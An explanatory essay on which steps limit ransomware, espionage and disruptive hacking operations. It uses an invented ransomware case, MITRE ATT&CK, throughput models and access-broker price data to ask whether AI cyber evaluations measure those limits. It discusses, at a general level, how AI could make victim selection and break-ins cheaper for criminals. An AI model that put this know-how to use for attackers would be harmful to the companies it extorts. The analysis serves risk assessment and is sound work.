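# Which steps limit criminal and state hacking operations, and whether AI cyber tests measure them

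## The steps of a hacking operation and who carries them out

A hacking operation is a planned attempt to break into other people's computers to make money, steal secrets or damage an opponent. Besides breaking in, somebody has to choose a victim, find a way in, pay for servers and keep the victim's security staff from noticing. Afterwards, somebody has to turn locked files or a few million stolen emails into money or useful information. Criminals and states both run such operations, which normally take more than one person.

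AI systems have become much better at the technical parts of hacking, especially finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and developers and governments mostly test them on those parts. AI systems that are very good at these steps could lead to much more harm if a lack of technical skill is what limits attackers now, but perhaps only a little more if most attackers can already get into more networks than they can profit from.

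The Oxford sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus, in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025), describes profit-driven cybercrime as an industry with a division of labour. He did fieldwork in 20 countries over seven years and interviewed almost 250 law enforcement agents, security professionals and former cybercriminals. The industry's trades include writing malware, hosting, stealing data, running scams, transferring money and managing the business itself. Some ways of turning virtual gains into cash require almost no technical ability. Lusthaus chose retired or arrested offenders over active ones, who have more reason to lie, so his account may lag behind current practice, although recent court cases fit it well.

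### One ransomware case from start to finish

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the victim cannot open them without a key the attackers hold. Much of it reaches victims through ransomware-as-a-service, in which a core group supplies the malware, a brand and a leak site, where the group names victims and publishes stolen data. Partners called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The case that follows, including its sums, is invented.

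Two affiliates look for a victim among the offers of initial access brokers, criminals who obtain footholds in networks and sell them, rather than picking a company and studying its defences. They find a working login at a manufacturer with 300 employees and yearly sales of $80 million, which can pay and probably has no security team awake at night. They buy the login for $3,000. This gives them initial access, the first unauthorised foothold in the victim's network, before they have hacked anything. They also need machines to run the attack and store what they steal, so they rent some from a "bulletproof" hosting provider, one that ignores complaints and police requests.

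The technical work starts with an ordinary employee's login, which gives access to very little. Over nine days the affiliates map the network, gain an administrator's rights and find the file servers and backups. They also need persistence, which means keeping their access despite restarts, password changes and defenders. A single alert on any of these days could end the operation. They copy contracts and payroll records to the rented machines. On Saturday night they run the core group's malware, and on Monday morning the factory cannot take orders.

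At this point only the broker and the hosting provider have earned anything. The company finds a note that demands $2 million and threatens to publish the payroll records. It calls its insurer and a lawyer and hires a professional negotiator. One of the affiliates negotiates for the attackers, although some groups have specialists for this. The company's technicians restore half the systems from a backup that the attackers missed, which weakens the attackers' bargaining position, but the directors still fear publication. After twelve days the two sides settle at $500,000. If the directors had refused to pay, the affiliates would have earned nothing from nine days of competent intrusion, and the company would still have lost its two weeks of production.

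The company pays the ransom in bitcoin. The core group takes 20%, or $100,000, and the affiliates keep $400,000. Because anyone can look up bitcoin transfers in a public ledger, the affiliates pay a launderer to hide the trail connecting them to the ransom. Some of the money passes through money mules, people who receive and pass on stolen money through their bank accounts. After the cash-out, which converts the ransom into money they can spend, the affiliates have perhaps $340,000.

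The US Justice Department describes much the same roles in ALPHV BlackCat, a ransomware-as-a-service group with more than 1,000 victims. Developers created and updated the malware and maintained the infrastructure, affiliates identified and attacked high-value victims, and both shared the ransoms. Three affiliates were Americans who worked in the cybersecurity industry. The department says they agreed to give the administrators 20% of any ransom, extorted about $1.2 million in bitcoin from one victim, split their 80% three ways and laundered it. Equal shares would be about $320,000 each, before costs.

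One of the three, Angelo Martino, worked as a ransomware negotiator. According to the Justice Department, he sold BlackCat confidential information about victims, including their insurance policy limits and internal negotiating positions, which maximised the ransoms they had to pay. This is a single case, and the department's account does not show how much the information raised the ransoms. Still, the criminals already controlled these victims' networks and found it worth paying for non-technical information as well. Investigators seized assets from Martino that the department values at $10 million, and his third of the one ransom can explain only a small part of that.

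How strictly people keep to one role is harder to establish. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) sorted nine fraud communities on the dark-web forum Dread into six stages, from technical capability to the extraction of money, and followed 50,761 accounts across them. Of these accounts, 71.6% wrote in only one stage, while the 8.8% that wrote in three or more produced 48.4% of all posts and comments. The 71.6% figure probably overstates specialisation, since an account that posts once can appear in only one stage. The data also come from discussions of fraud, in which ransomware crews may not take part.

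### Espionage and disruption

An espionage operation can look the same as a ransomware operation for most of its length. Suppose a government wants to know how much a neighbour will concede in upcoming trade talks. Its intelligence service picks the officials who are likely to know, gets into their ministry's network, and sets up servers that are hard to trace back to it. The operators then try to stay in the network for months, because the document they need may not have been written yet. They don't encrypt files or leave a ransom note, because the operation loses most of its value once the ministry notices it.

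In state espionage, collection and analysis take the place of payment. Suppose operators copy two million e-mails to prepare a trade minister for talks, and only forty of them matter. Translators and analysts have to find those forty, judge whether they are genuine and current, and write a report that reaches the minister before the talks start. If the report comes a week late, or the minister does not believe it, the operation fails even though the intrusion succeeded.

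Disruptive operations aim to cause damage by wiping disks, stopping a service or interfering with industrial equipment. The attackers don't need to collect a payment or analyze stolen information, so the technical work takes them closer to their goal than it takes a spy or an extortionist. However, a government that orders such an attack usually wants the damage to have some political or military effect, which it may not achieve.

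Real cases do not always fit these categories. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023), an entry in the catalogue of attack methods explained in the next part, notes that attackers may stage an extortion to distract from the destruction of data. The same entry lists Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group that stole and laundered cryptocurrency to pay for its operations, including their infrastructure. Such a state group depends on the launderer much as the two affiliates do.

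### Where MITRE ATT&CK begins and ends

Most defenders take their shared vocabulary for these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). MITRE is an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. A tactic is a goal that an attacker has during an operation, such as reaching more machines, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks now has 15 tactics and 227 techniques, and the newest additions include campaigns against US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

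MITRE lists 15 tactics in this order: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Stealth, Defense Impairment, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact. Older studies count 14 because Stealth and Defense Impairment were a single tactic, Defense Evasion, until the April 2026 release (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). The order is only a rough guide because an attacker may skip, repeat or reorder tactics, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025).

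MITRE's list begins well before the break-in, with Resource Development, which includes creating, buying or stealing infrastructure, accounts and capabilities. MITRE's *Acquire Access* (2023) covers purchases like the affiliates' $3,000 one and names the Medusa ransomware group as a customer of access brokers. The list covers the choice of victim less fully. It describes attackers buying data about targets they have already identified, or searching purchased data for openings, but it does not include judging whether a particular company will pay as a technique.

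MITRE describes the last tactic, Impact, as the attempt to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy your systems and data". It fits the disruptive operation almost perfectly, since 14 of its 15 techniques are things that attackers do to systems, accounts or data, such as encryption, disk wiping and denial of service. The other technique, Financial Theft, is the closest match for the second half of the ransomware case. It includes the ransom demand, the threat to publish and the leak site. MITRE's examples include a group that phoned and wrote to victims' employees to demand bitcoin within 72 hours.

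No tactic specifically covers negotiation, which means working out how much to ask, when to give way and what the victim can afford. Laundering appears only in the line about Kimsuky. For espionage, the relevant tactics are Collection and Exfiltration. These end once the data have left the victim's network, so the scheme leaves out the translators, analysts and minister who use the data afterwards.

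| Step in the invented case | Who does it | Where ATT&CK places it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | Affiliates | Reconnaissance, in part |
| Obtaining the first login | Access broker, who sells to the affiliates | Resource Development, Initial Access |
| Renting servers | Hosting provider, for the affiliates | Resource Development |
| Moving through the network and staying there | Affiliates | Persistence, Discovery, Lateral Movement and several others |
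| Copying and encrypting data | Affiliates, with the core group's malware | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact |
| Negotiating | Affiliates or a specialist, against the victim's negotiator | Impact, but only the demand and the threat |
| Taking payment | Affiliates and core group | Impact |
| Dividing the proceeds | Core group and affiliates | Nowhere |
| Laundering and cash-out | Launderer, money mules | Nowhere, apart from one example |

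ATT&CK exists to help defenders recognise and stop intruders in their networks, so none of this is a fault in it. A company's security team cannot see money being laundered. MITRE's *Detection of Acquire Access* (2025) acknowledges that even the purchase of access happens largely out of the target's sight, and advises defenders to look for the intrusion that follows.

MITRE has built a separate catalogue for people who do see the money. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven tactics. The last is Monetization, the conversion of assets, often stolen, into funds that the criminal can use. The framework includes a technique only if the financial institution can see its effects during the incident, and the first release deals with fraud against banks. It covers how criminals get money out of a hijacked bank account, but a ransom in bitcoin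 or a stolen negotiating brief still falls largely outside both catalogues.

The gap becomes a problem when researchers use ATT&CK as a list of everything an attacker has to get right, rather than for defence.

### Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and uplift

Most of the evidence on how well AI systems hack comes from two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained puzzle whose author hides a string of characters, called the flag, in a program or on a small server. Whoever finds the flag solves the task. Marking needs no human judge, so it is easy to run many of these tasks. Murray and colleagues use Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics and exploitation.

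A cyber range is a simulated network in which a person or an AI system attempts an attack with many steps, such as getting from one employee's login to control of the central servers. Testers record how far the attacker gets. This is much closer than a puzzle to the affiliates' nine days inside the manufacturer, but it normally leaves out the directors' decision about whether to pay.

What matters for harm is uplift, the increase in what attackers achieve with AI over what they would achieve without it. Murray and colleagues distinguish a higher chance that an attack succeeds (efficacy uplift), a larger number of attacks (volume uplift) and the ability to take on bigger and better-defended victims (target uplift). In their models the expected yearly harm from one type of attack is, in simplified form, a product:

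harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is calculated from the ATT&CK tactics that the attack requires, and the attacker must succeed at every one. No tactic covers bargaining or laundering, so a shortage of launderers can enter such a model only indirectly, through fewer attackers, fewer attempts or a different figure for damage. Murray and colleagues sometimes treat two early steps similarly, setting Reconnaissance and Resource Development to certain success and accounting for failures there by lowering the number of attempts.

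If 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, succeed one time in ten and do $500,000 of damage per success, they cause $100 million of harm a year. An AI system that raises their success rate to one in five doubles the harm to $200 million if the other three numbers stay the same, but they may well change. Easier break-ins could attract new groups, and the harm would then more than double. Or the existing groups, with 400 victims to bargain with instead of 200, could run short of negotiators and willing money launderers and cut back their attempts. If they do not cut back, the extra attacks still shut down victims' factories, even if no one collects a ransom.

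## How to tell which step is the bottleneck

A step is a bottleneck if easing it, with everything else unchanged, would noticeably raise the number of completed operations or the harm they do. If a group doubles its break-ins and then runs out of launderers, for example, laundering is the bottleneck. AI developers use the same word in their safety rules, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model could do both of these technical tasks without easing a shortage of launderers.

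People also use "bottleneck" to mean different things: a step that often fails, a step with too little capacity, or a step that takes up much of the crew's time. The same AI system can look very dangerous or fairly harmless depending on which meaning applies.

### One gang under three models

Suppose a ransomware gang breaks into 200 companies a year. In half of the intrusions, it gains leverage by locking files the company cannot restore or copying data the company wants to keep private. A quarter of those 100 victims pay $200,000 each, so the gang collects 25 payments totaling $5 million a year.

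If the operation is a chain of probabilities, the gang's income is a product:

income = intrusions × share that give leverage × share of those victims who pay × average payment

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the income, so 400 intrusions would bring in $10 million. Improving a step that succeeds at rate p can multiply income by at most 1/p, the gain if it always succeeded. Always gaining leverage would double the gang's income, and always getting paid would quadruple it. If the 200 intrusions come from 1,000 attempts, the break-in succeeds one time in five, so improving it could raise income the most, by a factor of five. These limits don't show how hard each improvement is, though, and no gang will persuade every victim to pay.

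Anterola and colleagues calculate an attack's chance of success this way, as do Murray and colleagues. The calculation changes when attackers have two ways into a network, because only one has to work. If phishing would get the gang into 30% of companies and a software vulnerability into 20%, and the two are independent, trying both would get it into 44%. Doubling the vulnerability's success rate to 40% would raise the total to 58%, only about a third more.

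The model easily goes wrong when success at one step is correlated with success at another, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect this correlation. Suppose half of all companies have weak security and half have strong security. An attack takes two steps, and each works 90% of the time against weak companies and 10% against strong ones. Each step works 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of success. The true figure is 41%, because attackers who get through the first step are mostly inside weak companies, where the second step tends to work too. An AI system that made the second step certain would therefore raise success from 41% to 50%, rather than doubling it from 25% to 50% as the averages imply.

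A capacity, by contrast, limits output only once the gang reaches it. Suppose the gang's launderers can handle at most $6 million a year. While victims pay $5 million, this limit has no effect, and hiring another launderer would add nothing. If the gang doubles its intrusions, its victims pay $10 million, but it can still launder only $6 million. It would have reached that sum with 240 intrusions and 30 payments, so the other 160 intrusions earn it nothing it can spend. In this model, the step with the least capacity sets the output, and expanding any other step adds nothing.

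The third possibility is that the gang is short of time. If technical work takes a share s of the gang's hours and AI removes all of it, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). If technical work takes 40% of the hours, the limit is a factor of 1.67, or 333 intrusions and about $8.3 million a year. An AI system that only made the technical work five times faster would give a factor of 1.47.

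Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example with a smaller share, in which writing a design takes 20% of a project's time. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and making it instantaneous gives 1.25. The same paper warns that real workflows are not serial and that AI may speed up several stages at once, which also matters for hacking. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers in the near term by "compressing key stages of the attack lifecycle". How much this helps them depends partly on how much of their time those stages took before.

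The factor of 1.67 also assumes that people can change jobs. If the gang's hackers cannot negotiate in the victims' language, their free hours don't help an overworked negotiator, and the capacity model applies again. If the negotiator was instead idle half the time because the hackers were slow, output could double.

So even if everyone agrees on how good the AI is, twice as many intrusions could bring this gang $10 million or $6 million, and free technical work could bring it up to $8.3 million or nothing extra. Real gangs probably face a mixture of limits. Some steps fail often, a few depend on scarce people, and everyone has limited hours.

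### How a type of crime grows

The three models take an existing gang as given, so they don't explain how many gangs there are or why some kinds of cybercrime become large industries while others stay small. *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) treats cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and uses a series of case studies to develop a framework of six factors that decide whether a new crime grows. Ransomware is the paper's example of a development that was capable of growing into a real problem, and it fits the framework roughly as follows.

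| Part of the framework | What it covers | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before the crime can start | Companies that cannot work without their files, and a way to pay strangers that avoids bank transfers |
| Barriers to entry | What a newcomer needs | Working malware, which affiliates can now get from a core group |
| Pathways to scale | How a small success becomes a large business | Recruiting affiliates and buying logins instead of finding each one |
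| Bottlenecks | What slows a business that is already growing | Possibly negotiators, launderers or suitable victims |
| Weak defenders | Why nobody stops it | Companies with no security staff at night, and attackers in countries that do not arrest them |
| Saturation | What finally ends the growth | Gangs competing for the same vulnerable companies |

The framework separates barriers to entry, which affect how many gangs exist, from bottlenecks, which affect how large each gang can become. Discussions of AI often merge the two. Suppose an AI system writes good malware for anyone who asks. The gang with 200 intrusions already has malware and gains little. But if 20 new gangs start up and each earns as much as the old one, together they collect another $100 million a year. They might earn much less, since they would be looking for victims and launderers in the same places.

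Criminals also find it hard to widen a bottleneck once they have noticed it. In a summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the framework's creators point out that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay for new products and services out of its profits, like a tech start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This probably applies less to a ransomware group that has already collected tens of millions of dollars.

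In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) use the same six parts to study how criminals adopt AI. They think the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and dealing with customers is a key barrier to scale for many cybercrime businesses, and that automating it could help them past it. If they are right, the technical share of a crew's hours may well be below the invented gang's 40%. However, they study underground forums and small services, and exclude serious organised crime and states.

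### Limits that tighten as attacks increase

Each additional attack is usually somewhat harder than the last, so a fixed ceiling like the $6 million for laundering is a simplification. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* bases its method on this gradual increase in difficulty. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind a week, something must keep them from carrying out 2,000. The institute looks for two kinds of dampener: diminishing returns at a particular step, and "thermostatic" responses, which grow with the overall volume of attacks. It calls a step "rate-limiting" if its returns diminish steeply.

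How many intrusions the invented gang would add depends on how steeply its nontechnical costs rise. Each intrusion brings in $25,000 on average. Suppose the next one would cost exactly that, with $10,000 for technical work and $15,000 for everything else, including the search for a suitable victim. If an AI system does the technical work for free, further intrusions are profitable until the other costs reach $25,000 each. The gang adds about 100 intrusions if those costs rise by $1,000 with every ten extra intrusions, but only about ten if they rise by $1,000 with each one.

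The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of attacks if it helps with all the rate-limiting steps, there is no important thermostatic response, and it does not help defenders as much. Requiring help with all the rate-limiting steps is more reasonable for large increases. It would be too strict for any increase at all, since the gang grows by 5% to 50% when AI relieves only the technical work. The requirement holds exactly when there are hard capacity limits, because the scarcest remaining step then stops the growth.

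The method gives different answers for different crimes. In a denial-of-service attack, criminals flood a website with traffic from hijacked machines. The institute expects AI to help little with crude floods, because attackers run short of easily hijacked machines and profitable, unprotected targets. It expects more attacks that imitate real visitors, such as by filling in forms, because attackers have to adapt these to each website and AI can do that work.

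For targeted phishing, the institute counts these steps as bottlenecks: finding targets, writing convincing messages, moving through the network, gaining higher privileges and finding the valuable data. It does not count the initial compromise, and for making money from the attack it says only "depends". Several of the bottlenecks are technical, which counts against the view that skill no longer limits attackers.

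These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *AI and Cybersecurity* describes the work as an early, partial draft made with a panel of cybersecurity experts. It compares each step with GPT-4 and with agents that did not yet exist, so its forecasts are more out of date than its list of limits.

Thermostatic responses come from victims, software companies, police and governments. More attacks lead companies to train staff and improve backups, and a large enough wave may bring arrests or sanctions. If the invented gang doubles its intrusions but companies improve their backups so that only 40% of intrusions give leverage, it earns $8 million instead of $10 million. Some attackers hold back to avoid provoking a response. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked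 a children's hospital. The institute also expects AI that improves the quality of attacks to matter more than AI that increases their number, because a gang that succeeds more often per attempt draws less attention for the same income.

Relying on these responses to prevent harm would be a mistake, because they come after the harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that more attacks may lead organisations that lag behind in security to invest in defence, but probably only after they have suffered substantial damage.

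### Prices, idle stock, queues and shocks

Outsiders can't see a gang's success rates or how its members spend their time, but they can sometimes see prices. When something is scarce, gangs bid against each other until its price takes up most of what they gain from it. Suppose a gang expects $25,000 from an intrusion, and an access broker sells logins for $3,000 each. If the gang still carries out only 200 intrusions a year, a shortage of logins is probably not what limits it, unless other costs use up the remaining $22,000.

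A low price shows that a service is plentiful more reliably than a high price shows that it is scarce. A launderer's fee also covers the risk of prison, so it could be high even if many other launderers were looking for work. Changes in price are better evidence of scarcity than the price itself. If attacks double and the fee rises from 15% to 40%, gangs are probably competing for too few launderers.

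Work usually piles up in front of a bottleneck, and the people after it have too little to do. Unsold logins suggest that brokers supply more access than gangs can use, and a four-day wait for victims who write to their attackers suggests a shortage of negotiators. These signs can mislead, because the unsold logins may belong to companies too small to be worth attacking, and a gang may leave bitcoin untouched because it expects the price to rise or the police to lose interest, rather than because it can't launder it.

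The most convincing evidence comes from a sudden change at one step while the others stay the same. If police close a laundering service and attacks fall and stay low for a year, the service clearly mattered, but this does not prove that laundering was the bottleneck before. The invented gang uses $5 million of its $6 million laundering capacity. If police cut that capacity to $3 million, the gang's usable income falls by 40%, although an extra launderer would have added nothing the day before. Only a rise in attacks after a step's capacity suddenly grows would show that gangs were short of it. A police operation also frightens people at other steps, so it rarely changes one step alone.

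A member of the Golden Gate Institute for AI's expert panel says that when an easy new way to exploit some software appears, ransomware attacks jump as gangs search the internet for vulnerable organisations. A couple of weeks later the gangs have run out of victims, and attacks drop until the next such exploit. This is fairly good evidence that a shortage of easy ways in limits ransomware attacks at least some of the time, and that gangs have enough spare people to carry out more attacks for a few weeks. However, it is one expert's recollection, without figures, and it covers attacks but not payments. If payments did not also rise, the gangs may have lacked negotiators or chosen victims who would not pay.

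Evidence about AI is harder to interpret because most sources cover only part of an operation. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) found that most reports of AI-assisted attacks disclose the final damage but not the procedure, which makes it hard to tell which step AI improved. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) starts its search for bottlenecks with detailed reconstructions of attacks, produced by the security company Mandiant. Mandiant gets much of this material by helping organisations recover from breaches and by monitoring clients' networks. Its investigators can follow an intruder closely there, but they have little chance of seeing a gang's dealings with its money launderer. For phishing, the framework lists the bottlenecks as gathering information about the target, creating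 the malicious file or link, and delivering it. These steps may all be difficult, but a list drawn from such material cannot show that they limit attackers more than the steps it leaves out.

### When bottlenecks move

The bottleneck can change over time, because attackers who relieve one limit work on the next, and a gang that earns more can afford to hire. But each limit still holds down income until attackers relieve it. Suppose the invented gang doubles its intrusions and finds launderers who can handle $12 million a year, but its negotiators can bargain with only 120 victims. A quarter of them pay, so the gang still earns $6 million. It gains nothing from the new launderers until it also finds more negotiators, and then its income rises to $10 million.

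A claim about a bottleneck needs to specify how long the bottleneck will last. Evidence can support or refute "laundering will limit this gang for the next six months," whereas "laundering limits ransomware" sounds like a permanent rule. How long a step remains a bottleneck depends on whether money alone can relieve it. A gang can rent more servers in an afternoon, but it may need months to find people it trusts with millions of dollars.

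Attackers can also redesign the crime to avoid the scarce step. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) models the value of an attack as the profit from each affected user times the number of users, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit. An attacker can therefore raise the value by making exploits cheaper, reaching more victims, or spending less to get money out of each one. Ransomware became popular partly because it can make money from almost any machine that stores data, without the attacker having to find a buyer for the data.

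Services that sell denial-of-service attacks made a smaller change to how they operated. Payment companies refused to process payments to them, and police arrested operators and hundreds of clients in 2018 and 2019. The services survived, some of them by accepting cryptocurrency, so card payments were the bottleneck only for a while.

AI may encourage this kind of redesign. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work but mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint. Under Gustafson's law, people with better tools can take on more of the work the tools do well, instead of finishing the same job sooner. The limit of 1.67 for the invented gang holds only while the gang keeps running the same kind of operation.

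Suppose the gang gives up negotiating and demands a fixed $20,000 from small companies, with AI doing the break-ins and answering the victims' messages. At the old success rates, it needs 2,000 intrusions a year to earn its old $5 million, ten times as many as before. A crew working by hand could not manage that many, but one with a good AI system might. The gang would no longer need negotiators, but laundering would still limit how much it could earn. With 4,000 intrusions, the victims would pay $10 million, and the gang could still use only $6 million of it.

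## Choosing victims and obtaining access

A gang first has to decide whom to attack, whether it wants thousands of small victims or one large one. Many companies have weak security, but far fewer also have money, something the gang can threaten, and directors who will give in. An attacker usually can't identify these companies without spending time researching them, and the cost of that time can determine whether an attack is profitable.

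### Many targets, few profitable ones

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, treats choosing victims as a problem of sorting viable targets from the rest. He calls a target viable if an attack on it makes money, so a target's wealth is not enough. An attacker who steals a banking password but can't make an irreversible transfer has failed, and has still spent resources on the attempt.

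Viability is invisible in advance, so the attacker scores candidates on what is visible, such as where they live or work, and attacks those with high scores. The average profit is then:

profit per candidate = d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C

Here d is the share of candidates who are viable. The attacker picks a share t of the viable candidates (the true positive rate) and a share f of the others (the false positive rate). G is the net gain from a viable victim, and C is the cost of a wasted attempt.

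Suppose a gang considers 100,000 companies, of which 100 are viable, so d is 0.1%. It picks 80% of the viable companies and 10% of the rest, so it makes 80 profitable attacks and 9,990 wasted ones. The profitable attacks bring in $100,000 each, or $8 million in total. If a wasted attempt costs $2,000, the gang spends about $20 million on wasted attempts and loses $12 million, or $120 per company considered. If a wasted attempt costs $200 and the gang is no better at breaking in, it spends about $2 million on them and makes $6 million, or $60 per company considered. The gang breaks even when a wasted attempt costs about $800.

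The gang in this example chooses companies about as accurately as surgeons choose patients for appendix operations, but at $2,000 per mistake it still goes broke. Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites figures for those operations of about 81% true positives and 10.5% false positives.

In the formula, f and C matter only through their product, so cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% helps the gang exactly as much as cutting the cost of a mistake from $2,000 to $200. Cheap automated sorting could do either. An AI system could read companies' public accounts and skip more of those that cannot pay, or check what a stolen login opens and give up after ten minutes instead of two days. At $200 per mistake, the gang breaks even when one company in 4,000 is viable, compared with one in 400 at $2,000. Whole categories of company that were not worth attacking become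 profitable, even if the gang gets no better at hacking.

The sorting has to be cheap as well as accurate, because the gang pays for it on every candidate, a cost that Herley's formula leaves out. If a person earning $30 an hour spends two hours on each of the 100,000 companies, the labor uses up the entire profit of $60 per company. An AI system that does the same work for $1 per company leaves $59.

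Herley describes a "Catch-22" that may limit such sorting. When viable victims are rare, an attacker must sort very accurately, but learning to do so takes many examples of viable victims. An established ransomware group has records of who paid and who refused, which a newcomer lacks. A general-purpose AI system can only partly replace those records, because it can estimate what a company can afford more easily than whether its directors will agree to pay.

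Newcomers may also run out of money before they find a victim. In the example, about one attack in 126 succeeds. A new gang with $20,000 can afford 100 failed attempts at $200 each, and there is roughly a 45% chance that none of its first 100 targets is viable. Herley argues that attackers with small budgets therefore stick to the most likely victims, even if a riskier strategy would earn more on average.

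Herley's "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" describes how scammers sort potential victims with little effort. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% mention Nigeria, although the name warns most readers off. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but each reply starts a long correspondence. An absurd story makes sceptical people drop out before the scammer spends time on them. Ransomware gangs can't get their victims to sort themselves like this, so they have to do the sorting or buy it from someone else.

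### Why most weak targets escape

The same reasoning explains why careless people mostly come to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that a criminal who attacks large numbers of people has to make a profit across all of them. Many people with a bad password therefore never lose money, as they would if security were only as strong as its weakest link. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. That calculation was reasonable in 2011, but it is less reliable if an AI system can search a million people's public posts cheaply.

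Variety among victims also protects them. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker profitably reaches 34% of the viable victims when they form a single group, but only about 2% when the same victims fall into 20 groups that each need a different attack. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, attackers concentrate on what many victims have in common and rarely attack programs with only a handful of users, because adapting an attack to each victim has been too expensive. AI that adapts attacks cheaply would weaken this protection, so in this respect technical ability does help with choosing victims.

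Herley's model measures the attacker's profit but not the harm to victims. An attack that shuts down a company counts as a wasted attempt if the owners refuse to pay. If AI makes wasted attempts cheaper, gangs can launch more of them, so harm to companies that never pay could grow faster than the gangs' income.

### What access brokers sell

Access brokers do part of the sorting for their customers. A listing on a criminal forum typically gives the victim's country, sector and claimed revenue, the type of access, the rights included and an asking price. *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, analyses 530 threads from five forums in the second half of 2025. The most common listings offered access through remote desktops and virtual private networks, which employees use to work from outside the office. Of the rights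 on offer, 42.9% were for an ordinary user on the company's network and 32.1% were for an administrator. A buyer with administrator rights can skip much of the work that the two affiliates did in their nine days inside the manufacturer.

Much of the data used to gain access comes from malware that copies passwords and browser sessions from infected computers. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) studied two shops that sold such data. Genesis Market sold everything from one victim's browser as a package, while Database Market sold single accounts. A criminal with access to one victim could sell that victim's accounts separately at a higher price. Sorting stolen data therefore adds value even if the person sorting it never breaks into anything.

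Prices for access to companies vary widely, so each average depends on what it includes. The cybercrime prevention firm Darkweb IQ gave its figures to Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, for *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. The training organisation SANS published another average for 2025.

| Source | Access on offer | Average price |
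|---|---|---|
| Darkweb IQ, in Chainalysis | Early 2023 | $1,427 |
| Darkweb IQ, in Chainalysis | Early 2026 | $439 |
| SANS | 2025 | $671 |
| Rapid7 | Three forums, a year earlier | $2,726 |
| Rapid7 | Five forums, second half of 2025 | $113,275 |
| Rapid7 | The forum RAMP alone, second half of 2025 | About $6,400 |

The rise from $2,726 to $113,275 in Rapid7's figures is weak evidence for the shift it infers towards larger victims and premium prices. Rapid7 added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had by far the highest asking prices. If every thread named a price and the other four forums averaged $5,000, DarkForums would need an average of about $265,000 to produce the $113,275 figure. A seller can ask for any sum, and Rapid7 does not report how many buyers paid. Among the older forums, prices rose sixfold on Exploit, where the victims' claimed revenue fell, and halved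 on BreachForums. Even the more believable RAMP figure depends mostly on two sellers, who posted 78.8% of the threads there.

Payments are better evidence than asking prices. Chainalysis traced at least $14 million to access brokers in 2025, about the same as the year before. SANS puts the 2020 figure at only around $1 million, though some of the growth since then may reflect better tracing. The brokers' 2025 receipts equaled about 1.7% of the roughly $820 million that ransomware groups received that year. The two totals cover somewhat different activity, because brokers also buy from each other, some of their customers are not ransomware gangs, and many gangs gain access themselves.

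Chainalysis also presents broker payments as an early warning, claiming in its summary that spikes in them typically precede rises in ransom payments and leak-site posts by roughly 30 days. But the 30 days appear to be the length of the period it examined rather than the delay. Chainalysis took the 25% of days in 2025 on which brokers received the most money and tracked events over the next 30 days. Ransom payments rose above their average almost immediately, and posts about American victims rose after a lull of around ten days.

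Access bought the same day can hardly explain an almost immediate rise. In the invented case of the manufacturer, the ransom arrived about three weeks after the affiliates bought the login. Busy periods may raise both kinds of payment, or gangs that have just collected a ransom may buy more access. A quarter of the year is about 91 days, so many of the 30-day periods overlap. *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026) reports that Jacqueline Koven, Chainalysis's head of threat intelligence, said ransomware groups' dependence on brokers has remained constant even as the groups split up and changed names. She may be right, but the 30-day pattern does not establish it.

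### Cheap because plentiful, or cheap because worthless?

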